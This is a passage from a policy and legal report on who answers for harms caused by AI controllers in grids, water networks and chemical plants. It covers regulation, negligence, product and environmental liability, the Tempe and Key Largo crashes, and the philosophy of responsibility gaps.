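A firm still needs to know where to set such a cap. Knight could work out how much money it could afford to lose, but the water utility could not work out a safe pressure without surveying its pipes. A rule like the SEC's makes it matter less that operators do not understand the controller, but it does not help when they have not measured the system being controlled. Knight's fine was less than 3 percent of its loss, so the loss was the stronger deterrent. A utility whose failures mostly hurt other people has less of its own money at risk,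 so deterrence depends more on the regulator's penalty.

### Naming one person

The SEC charged only the company. Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, introduced for banks in 2016 and for most other financial firms in 2019, also makes individuals answerable. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in that manager's area, the regulator can act against the manager personally, but it must prove that the manager did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that job. Senior managers may delegate, but only to an appropriate person, and they must oversee the result. A manager who hands work to an AI agent remains as responsible as if they had kept it, because the agent is not a person.

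The case of TSB, a British bank, shows what regulators can require of someone who depends on a supplier's technology. In April 2018 the bank moved its customers' accounts to a new computer platform built by its sister company SABIS, and many people could not use their accounts properly for weeks. The regulators fined TSB £48.65 million. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' soundness, also fined the bank's former chief information officer £81,620. He had not made sure that TSB obtained enough evidence to support its supplier's assurances that SABIS and its subcontractors were ready. The regulator did not expect him to have checked the code himself.

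Under the regime, a forum knows in advance whom to call to account. But whether a manager took reasonable steps depends on what they could have known and done, and the FCA's Mills Review of 2026 treats this as unresolved for AI. Reed and colleagues report that the review describes a possible gap in which the regulator cannot identify who is responsible for an AI's decision, or the responsible individual cannot exercise "meaningful human control". The FCA had earlier suggested that it was unlikely to accept an AI's autonomy as a defence, but the review leaves this question to a later reform of liability.

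The Mills Review says regulators and consumers should be able to find out what an agent did, on whose authority and with what result. It also recommends that the FCA build its own AI tools for supervising firms, partly because many firms rely on the same models, and a change to one model could harm customers across the industry before any single firm noticed.

The EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity is a partial equivalent for infrastructure. It requires the boards of energy, water and digital companies to approve and oversee their security measures, and allows countries to hold board members liable for breaches of these rules. It does not cover poor decisions that an AI controller makes when no one is attacking it.

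### Grid operators and industrial plants

On 14 August 2003, alarm software failed in an Ohio control room, and for more than an hour the operators did not realise they had stopped receiving alarms. About 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power that afternoon. Congress then made reliability standards legally binding. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the standards, and companies that break them can face heavy daily fines.

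The standards require a grid company to act, or order others to act, to keep its area reliable. Power plants and neighbouring companies must obey such an order unless doing so would be unsafe, physically impossible or illegal. The system operators who do this work in real time must hold a NERC certificate, and NERC defines a system operator as an individual. An AI can therefore advise on these orders, but someone with a certificate has to be in the control room. The standards also require a monitor that warns operators when their alarm software has failed, and give operators the authority to approve planned outages of their own monitoring equipment. These requirements apply whether or not the operators understand how the alarm software works.

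NERC has further rules for automatic schemes that disconnect plants or lines when a particular fault occurs. A regional coordinator must review each scheme before a company switches it on, and again if its logic changes. The owner must analyse every activation, and planners must re-examine the scheme at least every five years. A learned controller could hardly retrain daily under these rules. But they apply only to schemes that respond to predetermined conditions, so they might not cover a controller that adjusts a grid continuously.

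Industrial plants face fewer binding rules about AI. In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and its partner agencies hold people ultimately responsible for safety and ask owners to build in fallbacks so that an AI system can fail without stopping the plant. The guidance is voluntary, but a court or regulator might use it as evidence of what a careful owner would have done.

Older safety rules often require a "competent person" to be in control. *Governance, Accountability, and Regulatory Compliance of AI-Driven Autonomous Drilling Control Systems*, by Hnatushenko, Khomenko and colleagues, examines what that means on an oil rig where an AI adjusts the drill every 200 milliseconds. It finds that regulators have not said whether somebody with a dashboard and an emergency stop is still in control. The EU's infrastructure category covers the supply of gas but does not mention drilling, so the paper's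 claim that such systems fall squarely under it is doubtful.

They propose dividing the duties. The operating organisation would set the safe limits and maintain a fallback, the vendor would be responsible for training data and testing, and the integrator would be responsible for the sensors and for clear switching between human and AI control. The law would presume that the vendor or integrator was at fault if the AI acted within its certified conditions, and that the operating organisation was at fault otherwise. This would be quick to apply, but it gives a poor result for the burst main if the certified conditions were simply the engineers' pressure range. The controller stayed within that range, so the law would presume that the provider was at fault, although only the utility could have measured the pipe. The utility's missing survey would not be examined until the utility had lost an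 argument about the limits it set.

### Knowledge and control that sit with suppliers

Reed and colleagues doubt that regulation can keep focusing on the organisation that uses the AI. They argue that regulators assume a firm can predict the risks of its activity, control them and explain any failure. Each assumption is weaker when an AI agent chooses how to reach a goal. The developer may know the model's typical failures but not how anyone will use it. Another company may then adapt the model, and the firm that finally uses it knows what it is used for but not what choices were made earlier.

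Information fails to reach that firm for several reasons. Suppliers keep some of it confidential, and sometimes they do not know that they have created a risk. Some risks arise only when two companies' products interact, so neither company could have reported them. Regulation may also discourage a firm from looking for problems, because thorough monitoring produces evidence that the firm knew about them, while a firm that monitors little can more plausibly claim ignorance.

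Reed and colleagues suggest several remedies.

- Regulators could make firms obtain information and performance promises by contract, as the FCA does for outsourcing.
- They could regulate suppliers directly. The UK Treasury can already designate a "critical third party" whose failure could threaten the financial system, and that company must then assess itself annually, test scenarios and rehearse incidents.
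- Where the law asks for reasonable care, an AI could have to perform at least as well as a person would in the same situation.
- Supervisors could watch systems while they run, largely with AI, and have the power to suspend them.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 set a precedent for the human standard by aiming for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. That standard would be a weak test for the pumping controller, because an engineer with the same data might also have chosen 5.1 bar. The controller could also repeat a misjudgement at a hundred stations, whereas an engineer's would affect only one. Monitoring systems in real time would require a supervisor that understands them, and Reed and colleagues concede that regulators may lack the expertise. They also warn that a foreign supplier could face overlapping and contradictory rules from every country where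 it has customers.

The Microsoft-funded research covers content platforms, data protection and finance. It excludes AI that controls physical processes, where the authors say regulators rely more on testing and certification, so its conclusions may not fully apply to a water network.

### The case for one answerable organisation

Reed and colleagues would still hold the regulated firm primarily responsible, and there are good reasons to go further and hold it responsible for the whole operation. The firm decides whether to use the controller, where, and within what limits. If a provider will not explain how its product fails, a utility can refuse to buy it or restrict it to a narrower range. The provider usually has no say in whether the controller is connected to a corroded main.

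Dividing the duty also gives each company a reason to rely on the others, as Red Eléctrica did when it assumed that every power station would follow the rules. If one organisation must answer for the result, it has a reason to check such assumptions and to press its suppliers. There is some evidence that pressing suppliers works. Reed and colleagues report that the FCA's outsourcing rules led suppliers to offer special terms to financial firms.

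A small water company, however, has less bargaining power than a bank and may have to accept whatever contract it is offered. This is the best argument for placing duties directly on suppliers, particularly duties to disclose known failures and to help investigators. These duties can be added without reducing those of the operating organisation. The EU AI Act mostly does this for high-risk systems. For the largest general-purpose models, the EU's code of practice calls on providers to decide who inside the company oversees, owns, monitors and independently checks the risks, as the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains. An outside investigator would then know whom to question, but a specialised pumping controller would not normally be one of these models.

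It can still seem unfair to make a company answer for a risk it could not have known about. It is less unfair if the regulator separates the duty to explain from the penalty. The regulator can require the utility to explain the burst, compensate for missing knowledge with tighter limits and survey the remaining mains, and then set any fine according to what the utility could have found out. For this to work, the utility must not benefit from ignorance, so a regulator could specify the minimum monitoring and treat a missing record as a breach, whatever the record would have shown. In Spain, the panel could not explain why some plants had disconnected because their owners said they had no fault recordings.

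## Who pays and who is punished after harm

A regulator's fine goes to the state, so people harmed by a failure need another way to get compensation. Their options depend largely on what they lost.

Suppose a company in an EU country uses an AI controller to run a reactor that makes solvents. One hot night, the controller raises the flow of raw material by 8 percent. The new flow is within the company's limits, but the cooling water is warmer than any in the controller's training data. The operator has two minutes to veto the change but allows it. The reactor overheats and a seal fails. Vapour injures a woman who lives next door, and several tonnes of solvent run into a river and kill the fish.

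| Loss | Cost | Main routes to payment |
|---|---|---|
| The plant | €3 million | The company's contract with the provider, or its own insurance |
| The neighbour's injury | €400,000 | A negligence claim against the company or the provider, or a product liability claim against the provider |
| The river | €1.6 million | An order from the environmental authority to the company |

### Negligence

Negligence law varies by country, and much of the debate about AI concerns the English and American versions. Under either, the neighbour would have to show that the company owed her a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused a foreseeable kind of injury.

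American courts often judge reasonable care with a formula named after the judge Learned Hand, as Htin explains in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*. A company is negligent if

*B < P × L*,

where B is the cost of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose an independent cut-off that stops the flow when the reactor gets too hot costs €10,000 a year and would have prevented the accident. The harm outside the plant came to €2 million. If the company should have put the yearly risk at 1 in 50, P × L is €40,000, and it was negligent not to fit the cut-off. If 1 in 500 was a reasonable estimate, P × L is only €4,000, and it was not. A company that understands its controller poorly can argue for the lower figure.

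In judging negligence, the choice of precaution matters as much as the probability of harm. Htin points out that when an AI detects patterns no person can see, the burden of having a person verify its output approaches infinity, so failing to verify it may not count as negligence. The cut-off avoids this problem because it measures temperature rather than checking the controller's reasoning.

Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, argues that many people injured by AI will lose their negligence cases. A person breaches a duty of care only if greater care would have prevented the harm. When AI does something people already do well, such as recognising a bus, anyone watching can tell when it is wrong. But much other AI is useful because it finds patterns that people cannot, so its users have no principled basis for rejecting a particular output. If a doctor was right to use such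 a system, she is not careless for missing an error that no human could have detected. Holding her liable anyway would amount to *strict liability*, which requires no fault. AI could therefore reduce the number of injuries and still leave the remaining victims without compensation.

The law professor Ryan Calo imagines a hybrid car that learns it performs better with a full battery, runs its engine in the garage overnight and kills the household with carbon monoxide. Selbst thinks this is unrealistic for a tool with a single purpose, and he does not claim that AI will cause strange new kinds of harm. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, made a move in 2016 that baffled experts, but it was still playing Go. The neighbour likewise suffered an injury of a kind that chemical plants are known to cause. The case is difficult because the operator could not have recognised this particular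 change as a mistake.

More interpretable systems would help in some cases. Selbst describes a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as being at lower risk of death, probably because they had received emergency treatment sooner. Its developers had built it so that people could inspect the links it drew, and any doctor would have seen that this one made no medical sense. If the model had linked pneumonia to skin cancer instead, doctors would not have known whether to believe it.

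Selbst's argument is a better defence for the reactor's operator than for her employer. He was writing mainly about tools that advise individual users, and he assumes the decision to adopt AI was made before the user has to act. The company made that decision. It had months to buy a cut-off, tighten the limits or test the controller with warm cooling water, and none of these precautions required anyone to spot a bad command on the night.

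### Describing the risk broadly or narrowly

Abungu (2026) expects claimants in lawsuits over AI agents to describe the risk in general terms and defendants to point to the particular error. Here, the neighbour's lawyers would describe the risk as an overheated reactor, which everyone could foresee, while the company's lawyers would describe it as an 8 percent rise in flow combined with unusually warm cooling water, which perhaps nobody foresaw.

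Two British cases from the 1960s show how much can depend on how a court describes the foreseeable harm. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers had left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell in and caused an explosion that badly burned an eight-year-old boy. The judges held that the boy should win because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even though nobody could have expected an explosion. In *Doughty v Turner* (1964), a lid slipped into a vat of molten chemicals at a factory. A splash was foreseeable, but the lid reacted with the liquid a minute or two later and caused an eruption that burned a worker. He lost because no one at the time knew the lid could react that way.

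Abungu argues in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* that a new or obscure causal pathway should not make a harm unforeseeable. Otherwise a developer could escape liability because its system was hard to understand. The reactor case is closer to the manhole case than to the vat case, since any chemical engineer knows that too much flow and too little cooling will overheat a reactor.

Fraser and Suzor (2025), in *Locating fault for AI harms*, answer the foreseeability problem with systems theory, a safety engineering approach that looks for the causes of an accident in the whole system of people, software and equipment. According to Reed and colleagues, they argue that accountability is coherent only if the responsible party has knowledge and control at the same time. This shifts attention from the controller's last command to the parties who could have recognised a hazard and acted on it.

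At the reactor, the provider knew which water temperatures the training data covered, and the company knew how warm its water became in summer. Either could have discovered the danger by asking the other. A court could reasonably treat the failure to ask as careless, even though neither could have predicted the controller's command. But this approach depends on finding a precaution that somebody should have taken. If both companies had shared this information, and a sound, properly maintained cut-off had still failed, the neighbour might have no claim in negligence.

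### The UK statement on AI harms

Few cases about AI have reached the English courts, so the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a panel of lawyers supported by the Ministry of Justice, has tried to work out what judges would decide. It published the final version of its *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* on 7 July 2026, according to Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). It had consulted on a draft in January. Pinsent Masons notes that the statement does not bind any court.

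The UKJT finds no conceptual reason why negligence law cannot deal with AI. It expects contracts to settle most disputes between companies in the supply chain, according to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*. A contract would probably settle who pays for the €3 million of damage to the plant. If the provider's contract capped its liability at €150,000, the company would have to bear the other €2.85 million itself or claim on its insurance, unless a court refused to enforce the cap.

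The neighbour has no contract with anyone involved. Under the UKJT's analysis, the maker of a specialised tool may owe a duty to people like her if it knew, or should have known, that errors were likely, hard for users to detect and harmful. If the controller was built on a general-purpose model, that model's developer is unlikely to owe her a duty, because such models have too many uses to foresee.

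An employer is liable for the careless acts of its staff, but not for the acts of an AI, which is not a legal person. Whittaker says in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that the UKJT's analysis therefore depends on whether a human employee acted wrongfully. This gives the neighbour's lawyers a reason to blame the operator even when they want the money to come from the company. They could instead sue the company for its own failure to fit a cut-off.

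Some organisations owe a duty that they cannot delegate. A hospital trust that uses a supplier's diagnostic AI could be liable to a patient for a fault in the tool even if the trust took every reasonable precaution. It would then have to recover any damages it paid from the supplier.

The UKJT also considers what a court could do if nobody can explain the controller's choice. The usual test is whether the harm would have happened *but for* the defendant's breach. If the company failed to keep records, a judge can draw inferences against it. Experts can also simulate what the controller would have done with different inputs. Courts may also find it enough that a breach materially contributed to the damage. In *Fairchild* (2002), the judges went further and held that materially increasing the risk was enough, because scientists could not establish whose asbestos had caused the disease. No court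 has yet extended that exception beyond personal injury, so it might help the neighbour but probably not a company with a damaged plant.

Pinsent Masons reads the UKJT as saying that the more a system can do without people, the more likely its developer is to be liable. But A&O Shearman reports the UKJT's concern that courts may struggle to hold providers liable for highly autonomous systems unless the law develops. Both could be right, because autonomy weakens the case against the user but also makes the system's behaviour harder for its developer to foresee.

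The UKJT's confidence calls for some caution, because part of its job is to promote the use of English law. Its lead drafter, Matthew Lavy, did acknowledge to the Law Gazette that consultees had asked about "liability gaps". One such gap arises when it was reasonable for an organisation to use the AI but harm still results. Britain's strict liability rules for defective products do not fill that gap when the AI is pure software, because the Consumer Protection Act 1987 generally covers only physical goods. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, plans to review this.

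### The controller as a defective product

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 counts software as a product, whether a company installs it on a machine or supplies it over the internet. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It excludes free, open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

The neighbour could use the directive against the provider without proving that anyone was careless. She would have to prove that the controller was defective, that she was injured, and that the defect caused the injury. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after its sale. A controller that kept issuing confident commands outside its training conditions could well count as defective,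 although the provider might reply that its manual gave a maximum water temperature.

The directive eases the burden of proof. Once the neighbour has shown that her claim is plausible, the court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence, and if the provider refuses, the court must presume a defect. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if proving them is excessively difficult, especially because of technical complexity, and she shows that they are likely. The directive requires both conditions, although Htin describes this presumption as if the difficulty were enough. The provider can try to rebut the presumption.

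Here she would probably need the controller's log, which belongs to the company, but the disclosure rule covers evidence the defendant holds. To get the log, she might have to rely on national procedural law or sue both companies.

If the company's missing cut-off also contributed to the injury, the provider would still owe her full compensation and could then seek a share of it from the company under national law. The provider has a defence if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, but its own ignorance would not be enough. Countries may restrict this defence.

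The directive covers only the neighbour's €400,000 of the €5 million. Companies cannot claim under it, and it excludes property used only for professional purposes and damage to the defective product itself. The cost of restoring the river is a public loss, which separate rules cover.

A second proposal, the European Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, would have helped people bringing fault-based claims. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some circumstances, presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI's output. Claimants would still have had to establish the fault. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. Each country's law therefore still governs fault-based claims over AI.

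### The river

The Environmental Liability Directive of 2004 requires polluters to prevent and repair serious damage to water, land, protected species and natural habitats. A public authority enforces it. Anglers who lose a season's fishing get no compensation under the directive and have to claim under national law.

The directive places the duty on the "operator", meaning the person or company that operates or controls the activity, not the employee at the screen. National law may extend the term to anyone with "decisive economic power over the technical functioning" of the activity. An AI provider that ran the reactor remotely and decided how it worked might fit that description, but one that only sold the software probably would not.

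The company is liable for damage from a list of hazardous activities, including much of the chemical industry, even if it was not at fault. The authority has to connect the pollution to the plant, but need not show why the controller raised the flow or whether anyone understood it. For activities not on the list, the company is liable only if it was at fault and only for damage to protected species and habitats. A data centre that is not on the list could therefore damage a river and owe nothing under this directive.

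The company can avoid the cost if it proves that a third party caused the damage even though appropriate safety measures were in place. It might name the provider as the third party, but the controller was part of the company's own process, and without a cut-off the company would find it hard to prove that its safety measures were appropriate. The company can also avoid the cost if the damage resulted from following a compulsory order from a public authority. The directive does not cover damage caused by acts of war or exceptional natural events.

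Countries may also excuse a company from paying for the clean-up if it was not at fault and either a permit expressly allowed the emission or the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not suggest that the activity was likely to cause such damage. The permit defence would fail, because no permit allows a reactor to empty into a river. The knowledge defence would have a better chance, but the company would have to show that science did not recognise the danger, not just that its own engineers had overlooked it.

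Besides removing the solvent, the company must restore the river as far as possible, make up for anything it cannot restore, and compensate for the natural benefits lost in the meantime, usually with further environmental work. If the fish take six years to return, the company might have to improve another stretch of water.

### Strict liability and insurance

Strict liability is attractive for a system nobody fully understands because, as in the river case, the clean-up can start before the authority or the company has reconstructed the controller's reasoning. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It?* proposes similar liability for developers of the most advanced AI, by analogy with people who keep wild animals or blast with dynamite, who must pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful.

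Htin prefers negligence to strict liability. He argues that strict liability for unforeseeable harm is a tax on innovation, and that a one-time test for defects is poorly suited to a system that changes. The revised product directive partly addresses the second objection, because a manufacturer can be liable for defects caused by updates, or by a lack of safety updates, while the product remains under its control. The first objection is stronger, especially if strict liability applies only to AI.

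Suppose a plant has an accident once every 100 years when people run it and once every 200 years when AI runs it, and each accident costs outsiders €2 million. The expected harm is €20,000 a year with people and €10,000 with AI. If victims must prove fault when people run the plant, and can do so in a quarter of accidents, but the company must pay for every accident when AI runs it, the company expects to pay €5,000 a year with people and €10,000 with AI. It therefore saves money by keeping the more dangerous method. The Environmental Liability Directive avoids this distortion because its strict liability applies to the hazardous activity, whether people or AI control it.

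Strict liability also works badly against a company that cannot pay. A firm with €1 million in assets that risks €2 million of damage has no financial reason to care about the second million. Noema considers the extreme case of an AI that kills a million people and bankrupts its developer, and suggests punitive damages to deter uninsurable risks. For ordinary industrial accidents, compulsory insurance is more practical. Nuclear power has long combined it with strict liability. Under the main international conventions, the company that runs the reactor is liable without fault and must hold insurance up to a set amount, while suppliers are largely protected from claims. Victims know whom to sue, but the limits on liability can leave the public paying for a catastrophe.

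Insurance can also make plants safer. Htin suggests that a company will buy a safety measure if its premium is higher than the cost of the measure, but the company saves money only if the measure lowers the premium by more than it costs. If a €10,000 cut-off would lower a €30,000 premium to €12,000, the company saves €8,000 in the first year. If the insurer charges €30,000 either way, the cut-off is only an expense. Insurers also see accidents across many companies, so they may notice a pattern that no single company could.

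Hnatushenko and colleagues write that insurers cannot yet price cover for AI-controlled drilling because they have no court decisions or regulatory standards to rely on. They propose compulsory insurance for AI vendors, with premiums that depend on how varied the training data are and how often outsiders audit the controller. But while insurers cannot price this cover, it could be very expensive, or unavailable to small vendors.

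Neither strict liability nor insurance requires anyone to explain an accident. A neighbour harmed when a reactor overheats might receive a confidential settlement and never learn why it overheated.

### The moral crumple zone and the crash in Tempe

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crushes in a collision to protect the driver. She calls the operator a *moral crumple zone* when he or she absorbs the blame for a failure he or she had little control over, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her cases is Three Mile Island, where the operators took much of the blame although their instruments had misled them.

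The best-known case involving AI is the death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. On the night of 18 March 2018, she was pushing a bicycle across a road when one of Uber's experimental self-driving cars hit her. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car, and a television show was streaming on her phone.

The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and with each change it lost track of where she was heading. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians who cross the road away from a crossing. When the software detected an imminent collision, it delayed braking for one second, as Uber's engineers had programmed it to do to prevent needless emergency stops. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency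 braking during automated driving, and some months earlier it had cut the crew from two people to one.

The investigators named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. They listed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor supervision of drivers and lack of any measures against complacency as contributing factors. Uber reached a settlement with Herzberg's family, and in March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and a judge gave her three years of supervised probation.

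Htin's description of Vasquez as a "liability sponge" who absorbed the failures of the automation's design is only partly fair. She had working brakes, and the police concluded that an attentive driver could have stopped in time, so she had more control than Elish's definition allows. But Uber had assigned one person to watch a mostly reliable machine for hours, which decades of research on vigilance had shown people do badly. Her distraction and Uber's choices both contributed to the death, yet only she was criminally charged. That does not prove that the prosecutor was lenient with Uber, because convicting a company of a crime usually requires different evidence from convicting a driver.

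Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2023), in *What's my role?*, call the operator in such a position a "liability sink". They propose naming in advance the person or organisation responsible for each decision, action or omission. For the reactor, this might mean naming the chief process engineer as responsible for setting the highest water temperature at which the controller may run. Investigators would then examine the engineer's work before they examined what the operator did in the two minutes.

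### Benavides v. Tesla

An American jury divided the blame differently in 2025. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour, according to Insurance Journal (2026). It killed Naibel Benavides, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

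Carscoops (2026) reports that the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible and McGee 67 percent. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla owed roughly $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. McGee had settled with the families separately.

Tesla argued that the driver alone was to blame. The victims' lawyers never denied that he was careless, but they argued that Tesla let people use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and exaggerated what the system could do. The jury was able to find Tesla at fault on those grounds without knowing how the software had interpreted the intersection.

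In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn or reduce the $243 million award against Tesla, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict. Tesla has also pointed to a pre-trial agreement that it says limits punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026). If that means three times Tesla's own share of the compensation, the total would fall to about $172 million, but three times the whole compensation is $387 million, which is more than the entire award and so would not reduce it.

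Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. On 9 July 2026 the Washington Legal Foundation, a business-friendly legal group, asked the court to reverse the punitive damages, arguing in its *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) that Tesla had done nothing reprehensible. The same day, a coalition of business groups objected that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). The appeal was still pending in August 2026, so the verdict is weak evidence of what rule American law will settle on.

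Tempe and Key Largo also do not show that blame is moving from drivers to companies. Tempe was a criminal case about an employee testing a prototype, while Key Largo was a civil claim about a product on sale. The Key Largo jury still assigned two-thirds of the fault to the driver. Tesla's larger payment came from the punitive damages.

### How people divide blame in experiments

Psychologists have tested how people judge such accidents, mostly by asking them to read short invented stories. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), by Awad, Levine and colleagues, described crashes in which a car under the shared control of a human and a machine killed a pedestrian. Participants mainly blamed whichever one had made a mistake, but they blamed the human more when both had. This fits the idea of a moral crumple zone and the jury's split in the Key Largo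 case.

In other experiments, people judged machines more harshly than humans. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) compared accidents involving an automated car with similar ones involving a human driver. People made allowances for difficult conditions in both cases but blamed the automated car more. *Blame attribution asymmetry in human–automation cooperation* (Liu and Du, 2022) also found that people tended to blame automation more than a human for a comparable crash.

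These results conflict less than they seem to. Franklin and colleagues compared a machine in one accident with a person in another, while Awad and colleagues asked people to divide the blame for a single accident in which both had erred. People may hold machines to a higher standard in general and still put more of the blame on the human who was supposed to be watching. None of these studies used real juries, who hear evidence for days and have to agree on a verdict, and none concerned the operator of an industrial plant.

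An experiment with mock jurors suggests that operators also have a legal reason to follow an AI's recommendations. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked about 2,000 American adults to judge doctors whose patients had been harmed. When the AI had recommended standard treatment, participants judged doctors more leniently for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended an unusual treatment, rejecting the advice gave doctors no similar protection. If jurors treated control-room operators the same way, an operator who vetoed an ordinary-looking command and caused a costly shutdown could be judged more harshly than one who let the command through.

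The finding most relevant to the reactor operator is that people blamed a human more for an AI's error if the human could in theory have taken control, even when the human had no time or ability to do so (*The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues, 2024). A company that gives its operators a veto they cannot use well may therefore expose them to more blame.

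## Whether a responsibility gap remains

People sometimes blame an operator who does not deserve it, and in some accidents perhaps nobody deserves blame. Philosophers use the term *responsibility gap* for a harm for which someone seems to deserve blame although nobody meets the conditions for it. The burst main and the overheated reactor cannot settle whether such gaps exist, because in both cases a company skipped a precaution it could have taken. A fair test requires an accident without such a failure.

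Suppose a city puts an AI controller in charge of the gates in its storm drains. When people worked the gates, floods killed about four people a decade, and trials suggest the controller will cut this to one. The city has surveyed every tunnel, paid outside engineers to look for faults and fitted an independent cut-off that takes over if the water rises too high. Its operators practise manual control every week and have ten minutes to stop any sequence of gate movements. One wet night, the controller opens three gates in an order nobody has tried before. The water stays low, so the operator, who is watching closely, sees no reason to intervene. The sequence traps air in a tunnel, and the air blows off a manhole cover, killing a cyclist. No engineer had known that air could build up like this at such low water.

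### Matthias's argument

In 2004 Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, gave the problem its name. His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if she had enough control over what caused it and could have foreseen it.
2. When a machine keeps learning in use, neither its makers nor its operators can fully control or foresee what it does.
3. Such a machine will sometimes cause harm by doing something that nobody could control or foresee.
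4. So nobody will deserve blame for some of the harm these machines cause.

Matthias supports the second premise by discussing operating manuals. A manual lists what a machine will do, so people who follow it can control the machine, and they take on responsibility for the results. If the machine departs from its manual, the manufacturer is responsible. No manual can list everything a learning machine will do, and a machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors. In one of his examples, a lift system that adapts to the traffic in a building leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer might be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually reach their minimum, but it could not have predicted that particular wait.

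The lift example also shows a weakness in the argument. The manufacturer knew that the lift would sometimes keep people waiting, though not whom or when, and blame rarely requires more foresight than that. A man who fires a rifle into a crowd is to blame even though he cannot predict whom he will hit. Requiring foresight of the exact event, as the first premise might, would excuse him. The premise could instead require only foresight of the kind of harm, but people can often foresee that much about a learning machine, so the conclusion would cover far fewer cases. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, saying that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning.

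The cyclist's death is still a problem after this correction. Foreseeing a risk does not make someone blameworthy if the risk was worth taking. Anyone could have foreseen that storm drains might kill somebody, though not that it would happen in this way, and the city had good reason to think it was making such deaths rarer.

Matthias accepts that blameless accidents happened before learning machines existed. If a technician on Earth steers a Mars rover into a hole during a sandstorm, with a 20-minute signal delay, nobody is responsible and society bears the loss. He thinks learning machines will make such cases much more common, but he does not estimate how common.

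### Sparrow's killer robots

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, reached a harsher conclusion about autonomous weapons, that nobody can fairly be held responsible for what they choose to do. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers, and considers whether to blame the programmers, the commander or the machine. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong target, and an autonomous weapon can by definition make choices they did not intend. The commander accepted a risk by sending it into action, much as an artillery officer accepts that shells may land off target. Sparrow thinks this makes it fair to blame the commander if the weapon is merely unpredictable, but not if it really chooses its own targets. The machine cannot be punished because it cannot suffer.

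Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who have enough autonomy to escape their commanders' control but not enough to bear responsibility. He holds that a just war requires someone who can answer for the deaths in it, so armies should not use weapons that typically make this impossible.

The drain controller has no aims of its own in Sparrow's sense. By his reasoning, the city is responsible in the same way as the artillery officer, because it accepted the risk when it switched the controller on. His ban also depends on a rule about war, where killing people is part of the purpose. By contrast, cities keep their roads open although some road deaths are nobody's fault.

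### Four gaps, and what liability rules can close

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that the term "responsibility gap" covers four different problems, which can also arise with systems that do not learn.

| Gap | What is missing | In the storm-drain case | What liability rules can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | Nobody acted wrongly | Compensate the family, but not create a culprit |
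| Moral accountability | People who can explain their actions to one another | The operator cannot say why the gates opened in that order | Help a little, if a court orders disclosure |
| Public accountability | Officials who can justify their decisions to a public forum | The council may not know how the controller weighs one street against another | Help a little, if the case reaches open court |
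| Active responsibility | People who recognise a duty to prevent harm and are able to act on it | Missing only if the engineers had stopped looking for new dangers | Reward care, but only where a victim could prove harm |

Under strict liability, the cyclist's family could receive full compensation even if no one was at fault. That would close the financial part of the culpability gap but leave the rest open. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that focusing on who pays can distract people from preventing the harm. Liability does not cover risky conduct that happens to hurt no one, and a rich company may simply absorb the cost.

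Public accountability needs remedies other than damages, because automation moves discretion from officials to programmers and data analysts, who often work for private contractors. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite American welfare systems whose contractors could not or would not explain the errors in their software. Damages would not have told claimants why they lost their benefits. For the storm drains, the council could decide in public which streets to protect first and require the provider to show how the controller follows that decision.

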